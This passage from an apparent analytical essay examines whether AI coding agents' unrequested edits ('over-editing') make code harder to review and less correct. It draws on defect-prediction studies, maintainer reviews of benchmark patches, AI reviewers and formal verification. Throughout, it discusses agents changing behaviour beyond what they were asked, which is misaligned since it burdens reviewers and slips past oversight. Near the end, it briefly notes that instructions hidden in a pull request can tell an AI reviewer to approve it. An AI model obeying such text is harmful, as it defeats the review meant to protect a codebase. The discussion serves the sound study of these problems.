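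Cleanup submitted separately still takes work to review. Reviewers at Xerox tended to check that refactored code still functioned properly, as they would for any other change, and 9 of 24 developers said it was difficult to review refactoring promptly. *Deciphering Refactoring Branch Dynamics in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes earlier research in which refactoring changes took longer to get through review than other changes. A team may therefore decide that some improvements aren't worth the effort of reviewing.

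Edits to the same function can also be hard to separate, especially if the fix relies on the cleanup. An agent could instead ask before making the extra edit. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) proposes that the user approve an "amendment task" for any additional change, so that an automatic check of the agent's work can account for it. The proposal is untested, and frequent requests for approval would take up the user's attention, but the user would have agreed to each extra edit before the agent wrote any code for it.

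### Mechanical edits

Line counts can greatly overstate the work of reviewing simple edits. If an agent renames a function throughout a program, the reviewer makes one decision about the name, and a tool can confirm that nothing else changed. The same applies to automatic formatting.

*RAID* (2021) describes a tool that adds information about refactorings to GitHub's diffs. Eight professional developers used it for three months. The median number of lines they had to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for moved code, and from 113 to 55 for code extracted into a new function.

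These results support the objection, but tools can't yet recognise every harmless edit. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) tried to break down changes that don't affect a program's behaviour into known operations. When the researchers added 67 kinds of operation to those a detection tool already recognised, they could explain 77.5% of the changes, up from about a third. A reviewer would still have to read the rest to learn that they were harmless.

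Most of the unneeded code in Goel and colleagues' study changed what the program did. The argument that unrequested edits make an agent's work harder to audit is therefore much weaker for renames and reformatting than for edits that affect behaviour, such as new input checks and altered outputs.

### What a small diff leaves out

A small diff can also give false assurance, because the change may break code that the diff doesn't show. Suppose an agent changes a function to return a time in milliseconds instead of seconds. The diff might change only one line, but every part of the program that still expects seconds is now wrong. A larger diff that updated those parts would be safer, and the updates would count as part of the request.

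*Reviewing Beyond the Change* measured how often reviewers refer to existing code that a pull request does not change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects, 6.5% named a function, file or other item outside the change. In one case, an agent edited swapParent.ts, and the reviewer commented only "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent had not touched.

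The study used a program to match names in the comments with names in each project. The program missed many references and sometimes matched the wrong thing. Adjusting for the error rates in a checked sample gives a true share of about 9%, but this estimate is rough because the sample contained few missed references. Such comments were more common in larger projects. The pattern was similar for people's pull requests, so the need to look beyond the diff isn't specific to agents.

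Some of these comments probably identified files that the author should have changed. By the end of review, the pull request had changed about 11% of the files that reviewers named that were originally outside it, nearly 12 times the rate for other files in the same directories. But the study can't show that the comments caused these additions, and it has no record of relevant code that reviewers never noticed.

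This is a good objection to treating small diffs as safe, but unrequested edits don't help. They make the diff longer without necessarily adding the code the reviewer needs to see, and they take time the reviewer could spend reading the rest of the program. An agent could help more by listing the unchanged code that depends on its edit, although someone would still have to check that the list was complete.

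## Is a smaller change also more likely to be correct?

Each line an agent edits could break something, whether or not anybody reads the diff. Small changes might therefore be correct more often, as well as easier to check.

Suppose each edited line independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a defect. The chance of at least one defect is then 2.0% for a 20-line change and 7.7% for an 80-line change. If 60 of those 80 lines are unrequested, leaving them out removes about three quarters of the risk. Splitting the 80 lines among four pull requests removes none of it, because the chance of at least one defect across the four is still 7.7%. If size affects correctness in this way, an agent should write less code, but delivering the same code in smaller pieces doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

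### Predicting defects from change size

Researchers have spent about two decades trying to predict which changes will cause bugs, a field they call just-in-time defect prediction. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), Kamei, Shihab and colleagues analysed more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They built on a study of the software for a telephone network switch, in which Mockus and Weiss found that changes were more likely to cause a defect if they touched more subsystems and less likely to if the programmer was more experienced.

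To find which changes had caused defects, Kamei and colleagues mostly worked backwards from bug fixes. An algorithm called SZZ took the lines that each fix altered, found the earlier change that had last touched them, and labelled that change as the cause. The researchers then modelled the risk that a change would cause a defect, using its size, spread and purpose, the history of its files, and its author's experience. In both kinds of project, risk rose with the number of files a change touched and with the number of lines it added relative to the length of those files.

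The predictions were useful but rough. The model flagged 64% of the changes that had caused defects, and about a third of the changes it flagged had caused one. In the open-source projects, 37% of flagged changes had caused a defect, compared with 20% of all changes.

Much of this predictive power seems to come from size. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that a simple model using a single measure of churn, the amount of code a change adds or removes, can match much more complex models. But size is better for flagging very large changes as risky than for ranking ordinary ones. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) removed the largest 10% to 40% of changes from its data and found that defective changes became harder to tell from clean ones.

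Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, where they wanted to show reviewers how risky each change was. They had chosen small and medium changes so that participants could finish in a reasonable time, and size explains much less of the risk within that range. They showed the history of the author and the files instead, and reviewers with this information found more of the known defects. A newcomer's ten-line fix to a file with a long record of bugs may deserve more attention than its length suggests. Most of the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured is also in this range, where an extra 40 lines would change a prediction model's estimate fairly little.

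A larger change is riskier as a whole, but not necessarily per line. Kamei and colleagues asked how many defective changes a team would catch if it could read only 20% of all changed lines. If the team started with the changes that a model rated riskiest, it would catch 5% of the defective changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones, compared with 20% if it chose changes at random.

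This is probably because the riskiest changes were so long that they used up the reading time. A 1,000-line change with a 50% chance of being defective is riskier than a 50-line change with a 10% chance. But a team could read 20 of the short changes in the time it takes to read the long one, and on average two would be defective. A second model, which predicted risk per line, caught 35% of the defective changes across all the projects.

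The comparison is somewhat biased against finding that large changes are worse, because a change with five defects counts the same as a change with one. Still, it provides no evidence that splitting a change makes its code more correct.

The labels may also exaggerate the link between size and bugs. A change that touches more lines is more likely to be the last one to touch a line that later needs fixing, even if the bug was already there. If an agent renames a variable on a faulty line, SZZ attributes the fault to the agent's change.

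The bigger problem is that large changes often do harder jobs. A new payment system takes more lines than a corrected message and would probably cause more bugs even if its programmers wrote no unnecessary code. Two other measures of later problems also did not rise steadily with size: bug fixes in the study by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, and reverts at the company that doubled its output. To learn whether over-editing makes code less correct, researchers have to compare larger and smaller changes that do the same job.

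### Asking models to keep the original code

Zhu and colleagues came closest to this by giving each model the same broken functions twice. The second time, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt "Fix and complete my function". The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed all their tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, or about nine more functions out of 400.

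The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. When Zhu and colleagues had three models attempt 100 of the tasks eight times each, pass rates were again higher under the longer instruction, by 3.3 to 3.6 points. On these tasks, at least, asking for smaller edits didn't make the code less correct overall and probably helped a little.

The repairs may have passed for some reason other than their smaller size. The added instruction also implies that most of the existing code is sound, so the bug must be somewhere specific. A model that uses this information may search harder for one wrong line instead of rewriting the function around it. Its edits would then be smaller and more often correct, without either causing the other. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the instruction leads the model to treat the existing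 code as evidence.

They also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B.

| Extra instruction | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three edited lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |

The three-line limit produced the smallest edits but almost no gain in correctness, while the instruction to locate the bug first had the highest pass rate. This fits the idea that finding the bug matters more than keeping the edit short. However, the best and worst pass rates differ by only nine functions, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

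The tasks also favour small edits by design. Every function was one or two small errors away from a version known to work, so a rewrite offered little benefit and risked adding new errors. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, a reward based on edit size led to a higher pass rate (77.5%) than one based on correctness alone (73.5%). They attribute this largely to how they built the tasks, in which a correct solution is one with minimal edits.

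Some evidence suggests that smaller changes did contribute to correctness. Across the 50 settings, the models that reduced their excess the most also tended to gain the most in correctness, with a correlation of about 0.6, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' results. GPT-5.4 with reasoning, for example, cut its excess from 0.39 to 0.23 and gained almost nine points. But models that over-edited heavily also tended to start with lower pass rates, so they had more room to improve. There are also clear exceptions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning nearly halved its excess and gained one point, while Kimi K2.5 without reasoning gained ten points with a reduction half as large.

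The result on real bugs is less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues trained models to make small edits, then tested them on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that people had written in Java projects. Training cut the smaller model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060, but its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. A larger model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. With pass rates this low, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but neither model's pass rate rose.

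A better experiment would take large repairs that failed, remove the edits unrelated to the bug, and run the tests again. If many of the trimmed repairs passed, the extra edits must have caused their earlier failures. The published averages can't show whether extra edits cause failures, because Zhu and colleagues measured excess edits in repairs that passed.

### Small patches that only look right

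Large edits often pass their tests, as did the 530 heavily over-edited repairs that Zhu and colleagues categorised. GPT-5.5 had a higher average excess than DeepSeek V3.2 when both used reasoning, but it also repaired more functions (82% against 76%). Among the bug types that led to the most over-editing, errors in where a list slice begins or ends had both the largest excess and the highest pass rate, at 87%. Models could evidently fix these bugs but rewrote the surrounding code anyway.

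Passing tests is weak evidence that a repair is correct, and some of those repairs changed outputs that the tests didn't examine. But small patches can also pass the tests and be wrong. Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests and correct only if it fixes the bug. Zhu and colleagues trace this distinction to work including a 2015 analysis by Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard of systems that generate candidate patches and keep the ones that pass.

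Suppose a monthly sales report crashes because an earlier step mistakenly discards all the orders from one region, so the program divides by zero. The smallest plausible patch takes two lines and makes the report show an average of zero when there are no orders. The crash stops, and a test that checks for it passes. But the region's orders are still missing, and there is no longer a crash to reveal the problem. A correct patch would have to change the earlier step, which might take 30 lines in another file.

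If a program crashes while calculating an average, deleting the calculation would stop the crash, as would a real repair. If no test checks the average, a system that searches for the shortest passing patch won't favor the repair over the deletion. A preference for small edits can make this problem worse when the tests are weak, because hiding a symptom often takes less code than removing its cause.

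Training can teach a model to make tiny edits while making it much worse at repair. In one version of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues put one bug in each program. An untrained Qwen3-4B repaired 74.5% of the programs, with an average excess of 0.089. When they trained it to copy the minimal repairs, the excess of its successful repairs fell to almost zero, but it repaired only 39.0% of the programs. When they instead trained it to prefer its smallest working repair over its largest, the excess fell to 0.013 and the success rate to 64.0%.

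Reinforcement learning that rewarded both passing tests and small edits did better, with an excess of 0.024 and a success rate of 75.3%. Making small edits probably didn't cause the other methods to fail. The copying model had overfitted to the kinds of bugs in its training examples, and it also got worse at programming in general. But ranking these models by how little code they changed would have put the worst one first.

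Some bugs have no small correct fix. If a website, a phone app and a file importer each have their own copy of the rule for valid passwords, correcting one copy leaves the other two wrong. Many concurrency defects, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, also need larger fixes because every part that uses the shared data may need to follow a new rule. A study of four operating systems by Yin and colleagues, cited by Kamei and colleagues, found that concurrency defects were the hardest to fix correctly.

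Yin and colleagues also found that between 15% and 24% of developers' fixes were incorrect and affected users, and that the people responsible usually didn't know enough about the code they were changing. This suggests that an agent should read more of a program before it edits, even if it edits very little. A reviewer can't tell from a short diff whether the agent did this.

### What maintainers refuse to merge

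Maintainers can catch some of the problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old. The maintainers knew that some pull requests came from people and some from AI, but METR did not tell them which were which.

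The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

METR asked for one main reason for each refusal:

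- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly resolve the issue, or had bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touched unrelated code and caused breakages there.
- **Code quality:** the code was verbose, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.

Refusals over failures in core functionality are direct evidence that a patch can look plausible but be wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many of the refusals were for fundamental functional errors rather than style. If an agent fails to solve the problem, a smaller patch won't be any more correct.

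The other two reasons have more to do with over-editing. Smaller changes would most plausibly improve correctness in the "breaks other code" category, because an agent can't break unrelated code that it leaves alone. Verbose code mostly affects whoever has to read it later. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and GPT-5 also over-edited more than any other model Zhu and colleagues tested. But that is only one model, and METR did not compare the sizes of the patches that maintainers accepted and refused.

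METR made the agents' patches easier to accept by removing stray debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore whether a patch included proper tests. But the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to feedback, as a developer normally would. METR suggests that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, so the maintainers' rejections don't show a limit on what the models can do.

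Newer models may also do better, but this benchmark is no longer a good way to find out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This could affect patch size as well as correctness, because a model that remembers the developers' fix may write one of the same length. The benchmark would then understate how large agents' patches are on unfamiliar code.

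### If a perfect checker existed

Suppose a checker could establish, without error, everything a program does for every possible input. What the checker compared the program with would determine which reasons for preferring small changes still applied.

If the checker tested for everything people wanted from the program, any change that passed would be correct at the time, so a 5,000-line rewrite that passed would be as safe as a smaller patch. The agent might need more attempts to get a large change approved, but that would only take more time and computing power. People would not need to read the diff to find defects.

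No request contains that much information, though. A more realistic checker would confirm that the program meets the request and list every other change in its behaviour. If an agent made a report leave out customers with no address, the checker could prove that the report does so but not that anyone wants this, so a person would still have to decide. The number of decisions would depend on how many behaviours the agent changed, not how many lines it edited. A one-line change to how often the program retries a payment would add a decision, but renaming a function in 200 files would not.

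People also change their minds about what they want, so they would still benefit from being able to undo one new behaviour without losing the others.

Maintenance would remain a concern even with the checker that knows what everyone wants, because correct code can still be hard to change. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each repair added to a function's cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches and nesting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's successful repairs added an average of 2.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's added 0.2. Asking the models to keep the original code reduced the average addition by about 27%.

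*Does Code Decay?* (2001) found signs that software gets harder to maintain as people keep changing it, based on how widely changes spread through a program, how its division into modules broke down, and how likely changes were to cause faults. But nobody seems to have followed over-edited AI code for long enough to measure how much work it takes to maintain.

The table shows how the evidence bears on the three reasons.

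| Reason to prefer small changes | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present correctness | Larger changes more often cause defects (Kamei and colleagues); asking models to keep the original code raised pass rates by 2.3 points (Zhu and colleagues) | Large changes do harder jobs; smaller edits did not raise pass rates on real Java bugs | Disappears |
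| Ease of checking | Reviewers found 59% of defects in a small change and 35% in larger ones (Baum and colleagues) | The changes also differed in content; mechanical edits need little reading | Shrinks to deciding whether people want each new behaviour |
| Later upkeep | Over-edited repairs add complexity (Zhu and colleagues); maintainers refuse some working patches for code quality (METR) | No long-term study of over-edited AI code | Remains |

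Upkeep is a reason to keep the program simple, which is different from keeping the diff short. If three copies of a discount calculation contain the same bug, an agent could correct each copy with a three-line diff or replace all of them with one shared function. The shared function might take a 100-line diff, but it leaves less code to maintain and only one place to make the next correction. An agent that always made the smallest edit would never write the shared function, and after 50 of its fixes the program might be full of special cases.

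This reason would weaken if agents took over all the maintenance, since a perfect checker would catch any mistake they made by misreading complicated code. But the agents would still spend time and computing power working through unnecessary code, and people would find it harder to understand the program for themselves.

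## Can large changes be checked without a person reading every line?

No perfect checker exists, so a team that can't read every line has to rely on imperfect checks. Some tools help a reviewer decide what to read. Others review the code automatically, or test what the program does so that nobody has to infer its behavior from the code. How much these tools reduce the importance of change size depends on what people still have to read and how many defects get through.

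### Splitting a change

The usual advice is to split a large change. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested this with a change of about 100 lines across seven files in a small arcade game. The change combined a refactoring with new behaviour for one of the enemies, and the researchers planted three defects in it. Fourteen people reviewed everything in one pull request, and another 14 reviewed the same code in two, with the refactoring separate from the new behaviour. All of them had first added three features to the game, so they knew something about the code.

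| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. It comes from seven comments, and the researchers didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be a fluke. Screen recordings showed that people with two pull requests looked at more of the surrounding code, which plausibly explains the difference. One reviewer of the combined change, for example, wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method.

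People had the same amount of code to read after splitting and spent about the same time on it, so it isn't very surprising that splitting didn't help them find defects. In the simple model of attention used earlier, splitting an 80-line change into four equal pull requests leaves the chance of finding a given defect at 39% if the total review time stays the same.

Splitting might help more with changes of 500 or 1,000 lines, which this experiment didn't test. It also still lets a team reject or undo one part of a change and keep the rest. But the total number of lines still matters just as much unless splitting leads people to spend more time reviewing, for example because several reviewers share the work.

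### Risk scores

A reviewer with limited time could concentrate on the riskiest code. Yu and colleagues tested this with Gherald, a prototype that showed reviewers the history of a change's author and files. Each participant ranked three changes to a Java library by risk, then searched them for defects. The 26 participants with Gherald found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for the 22 without it. The Gherald group also found more defects per hour, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

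The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 90 finished, and the researchers excluded 42 of those for reasons such as reporting no defects without opening the diff. The result could also depend on which changes people happened to get, because nobody found the defects in the hardest one.

Gherald doesn't show whether risk scores help with large changes, because the experiment excluded changes of more than 200 lines or ten files. Even on these small changes, people with the tool missed 70% of the known defects. The score for an author's experience would also be hard to apply to a coding agent, whose long record on a project may come from several models.

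### Comparing a change with its purpose

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system that Meta built to help people review its agents' work. It goes through the following steps:

1. A language model lists what the developer wanted, using the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title and description, and any plans or linked documents. It doesn't see the code.
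2. A model reads the code without the description and lists in plain language what the change does.
3. A model compares the two lists and gives the change a "drift" score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the agent left out something the developer wanted or made harmful additions.
4. A separate tool, Spotlight, picks out the few parts of the diff that most need a person's attention.

Comparing the two lists should reveal unrequested edits. If an agent corrects a misspelt message and also changes how often the program retries a payment, the second list should mention the retries and the first should not. However, ARCTIC doesn't penalise unrequested changes that it rates as beneficial, so a model determines whether an addition is welcome. That is often the decision the reviewer most needs to make.

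Maddila and colleagues tested ARCTIC's drift scores on 118 changes that people had already scored. ARCTIC matched the human score on a five-level scale for 64% of the changes, and most of its mistakes were off by one level. People agreed with 95% of its perfect-alignment scores. But it correctly identified only about 35% of the changes with moderate or significant drift. Those levels are meant for noticeable or substantial harmful additions and for partly finished work.

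Spotlight did much worse. The researchers ran it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. In about 90% of them, none of its top five findings identified both the problem and its location. Meta's previous AI reviewer failed on 97%. Some of Spotlight's other findings may have been real defects that the human reviewers missed, since the test only counts problems that people raised. Still, anyone who read only the highlighted code would probably miss most of the problems a colleague would have noticed.

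Meta nevertheless lets some changes take effect without prior review by a colleague. If the drift score is low and Spotlight highlights nothing, the author can declare the change correct and add it to the shared code. Meta has attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. This is a little worrying, because a system that selects well-aligned changes should produce fewer reverts than average. But the difference might come from very few cases, because only 78 authors a week were completing the process.

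The drift score may also help authors before anyone else looks at the change. Between versions, authors who saw the score reduced their drift by about six points more than those who didn't. But the authors who saw it had chosen to use the new interface, and the difference wasn't significant in a second statistical test.

ARCTIC could make diff size matter less for spotting unrequested behaviour, because comparing two short lists is quicker than reading 1,000 lines of code. That only works if the lists are complete. A well-written list might also lead people to check only what it mentions, which is one possible explanation for the low defect density in the Cisco reviews that came with authors' notes. Spotlight misses far too many ordinary defects for people to skip the rest of the diff.

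### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every line of a large change without getting bored or tired, but developers act on few of its suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people.

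The other 83% of AI suggestions weren't necessarily wrong. An author can usually ignore a bot, whereas a colleague can often withhold approval until the author responds, and some correct suggestions aren't worth the trouble. Adoption rates also don't measure how many defects the AI reviewers missed.

Zhong and colleagues provide little evidence about AI reviewing AI-written code. Of the 155,397 review conversations that agents started, only 928 were about an agent's code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. The agent suggestions that developers adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's suggestions did, so an AI reviewer can make a change larger while checking it.

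AI reviewers also tend to comment on less important things. At Meta, 26% of AI comments were about correctness and 2% were about security, compared with 44% and 19% of human comments. This comparison is unfair to the AI, because the human comments had all led to improvements in the code, while the AI comments were a random sample. Among the AI comments that authors acted on, the mix of subjects was almost the same as in the human comments.

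*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured reviewers' mistakes more directly. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the tests in SWE-benchVerified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the original issue, explore the code and run their own tests, but they had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

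| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
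| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The figure was 55% under the original labels, 11 of which the researchers corrected after the reviews. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make the results look bad.

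A reviewer like this is still useful. About one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones, so a batch of 600 would contain about 100 wrong patches. Opus at high effort would reject about 55 of the wrong patches and about 29 correct ones. Wrong patches would make up 9% of those it accepted, down from 17% of the whole batch.

The stricter tests may have been too demanding. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that reread the issue judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the test checked. It found only six patches that clearly failed to meet a requirement in the issue, and Opus at high effort accepted just one of those. Across all settings, in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewing model described the defect but passed the patch anyway. In many cases, the difficulty may have been deciding whether the behaviour mattered,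 which depends on what people wanted from the program.

Results on private code may also differ, because Opus remembered many of Django's official fixes. It accepted wrong patches more often when it could reproduce the whole fix from memory (57% at high effort) than when it could reproduce only part (31%). It may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking whether the patch worked.

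AI review costs much less than a person's time, so the size of a change matters less in that respect. Shen and colleagues did not test whether AI reviewers also miss a larger share of the defects in large changes. They varied only the model and its effort, not the size of the patch.

### Shared blind spots

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that an AI reviewer might miss the same defects that the coding agent failed to avoid. If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of defects get past both. If they always miss the same defects, 40% still get through.

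Shen and colleagues' results are in between. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they both accepted 21. Some overlap is expected, because some defects are hard for any reviewer to catch, including people.

Zietsman ran three experiments, each with five short functions that had one planted bug apiece. Claude found every textbook bug, such as an off-by-one error. It was less reliable when the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. In the third experiment, four AI tools each reviewed five functions of this kind five times. The table shows how many of each tool's five reviews of a function found the bug.

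| Rule the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which codes can be a main medical diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digits in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude confidently gave the swapped times as the official rule. Gemini caught the mistake every time, so using models from different companies can help. But no combination of these four models would have caught the error in the diagnosis codes, and they would likely also miss violations of a rule that exists only in a company's internal documents.

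### Specifications

Zietsman proposes writing down what the program must do in a form that a computer can test. One specification states that if a list has ten items and each page shows five, the second page must contain items 6 to 10. The computer runs the program on this example and reports whether the result is right, without relying on any model's assessment of the code.

Specifications like this caught every bug in the three experiments, but that was almost guaranteed, because each one targeted a bug that Zietsman had planted. A real team has to write its specifications without knowing where the bugs will be. Zietsman also lists defects that specifications can't easily catch, including timing problems that appear only when the system is running, and poor structure in code that behaves correctly. If a specification is wrong, a program that does the wrong thing will pass the tests.

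Unrequested edits can also go undetected. If no example includes a customer without an address, an agent can drop all such customers from a report and still pass every test. A team would need examples of the behaviour it wants to keep as well as the behaviour it is asking for.

The same tests can check a 20-line patch or a 5,000-line rewrite, so the size of a change hardly matters for anything the specification covers. But a larger change has more chances to alter something the specification doesn't mention. People also have to read the specification, and if an agent writes hundreds of examples for it, reading them is much the same problem as reading a long diff.

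### Machine-checked proofs

Tests only try particular inputs, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible one. Someone states a property of the program in mathematical terms, and a person or an AI writes a series of logical steps to prove it. A small program called a proof checker checks that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody needs to read the proof, so Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

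Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with a partner called Theorem, has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what the computer runs.

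According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. These programs normally feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs don't show that the library is correct in every respect. They also assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, so they would not cover a fault in the real hardware.

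People no longer have to read the code to check for crashes within those limits, however much of it an agent has changed. A new version would need a new proof, but an AI could write that too. However, a program can finish normally and still do the wrong thing, such as leaving customers without an address out of a report or charging someone twice.

Proving that a program does what people want requires a much fuller statement of what they want, and that statement can contain mistakes. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude verified the mathematics behind the company's VEIL project, but an error in the material that the proof checker assumed was correct made one theorem weaker than intended. A proof checker can't detect this kind of error, since a weaker theorem can still have a valid proof. Claude had also proved the stronger version. Succinct found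 most of the problems only after it built a tool to help people audit the work, and it recommends building one early.

With proofs, the amount people have to check therefore depends on the length of the statements and definitions rather than the length of the diff. The statement and definitions for "this program never crashes" can stay the same while the code changes completely. For a new feature, people might have to read several pages of mathematics, which few programmers can do with confidence.

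### Should people check AI's work at all?

Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that people should not be the ones who check what AI produces, because review works only if the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds. An AI can write in seconds what takes a developer a day. Reviewers who can't keep up start checking less carefully and eventually approve everything.

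*The End of Code Review*, also by Monperrus, proposes that an independent agent review each change and that people step in only if the agent is unsure or the change is especially risky. Monperrus argues that requiring a human reviewer slows everyone down and gives a false sense of security. The company that doubled its output has moved partly in this direction. AI tools reviewed most of its changes, and substantive human review became rarer.

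The argument about speed is a convincing criticism of human review, but it doesn't establish that AI review is good enough to replace it. Monperrus suggests accepting a change only if several independent agents all approve it. If each Django patch had needed approval from both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort, 21 of the 55 wrong patches (38%) would still have passed. That is only slightly better than either model alone, though models from different companies might do better.

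An attacker can also hide instructions in a pull request that tell an AI reviewer to approve it, a weakness human reviewers don't have. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence.

Somebody also has to decide what the software should do. Monperrus largely accepts this and expects developers to spend more time writing precise requirements. People would also keep responsibility for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. That exception could be very large, because an unrequested edit is by definition outside the request. An agent would have to recognise that it lacked the relevant requirement. In the aircraft fuel example, Claude was confident about the wrong rule, so it would have had no reason to ask a person.

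The last reply is that people remain answerable for the software. Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person to take responsibility, but thinks ethical questions should be dealt with in planning a system and in monitoring it after release. This is partly reasonable, since a person who approves a change without reading it adds little beyond a name. But whoever is answerable must still be able to find out what an agent changed and reverse it. A reliable list of changes in behaviour might help them more than a 5,000-line diff.

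Monperrus also takes the amount of code as given and looks for a faster way to check it. Some of that code comes from edits nobody asked for, and an agent that didn't make them would reduce the amount to check.
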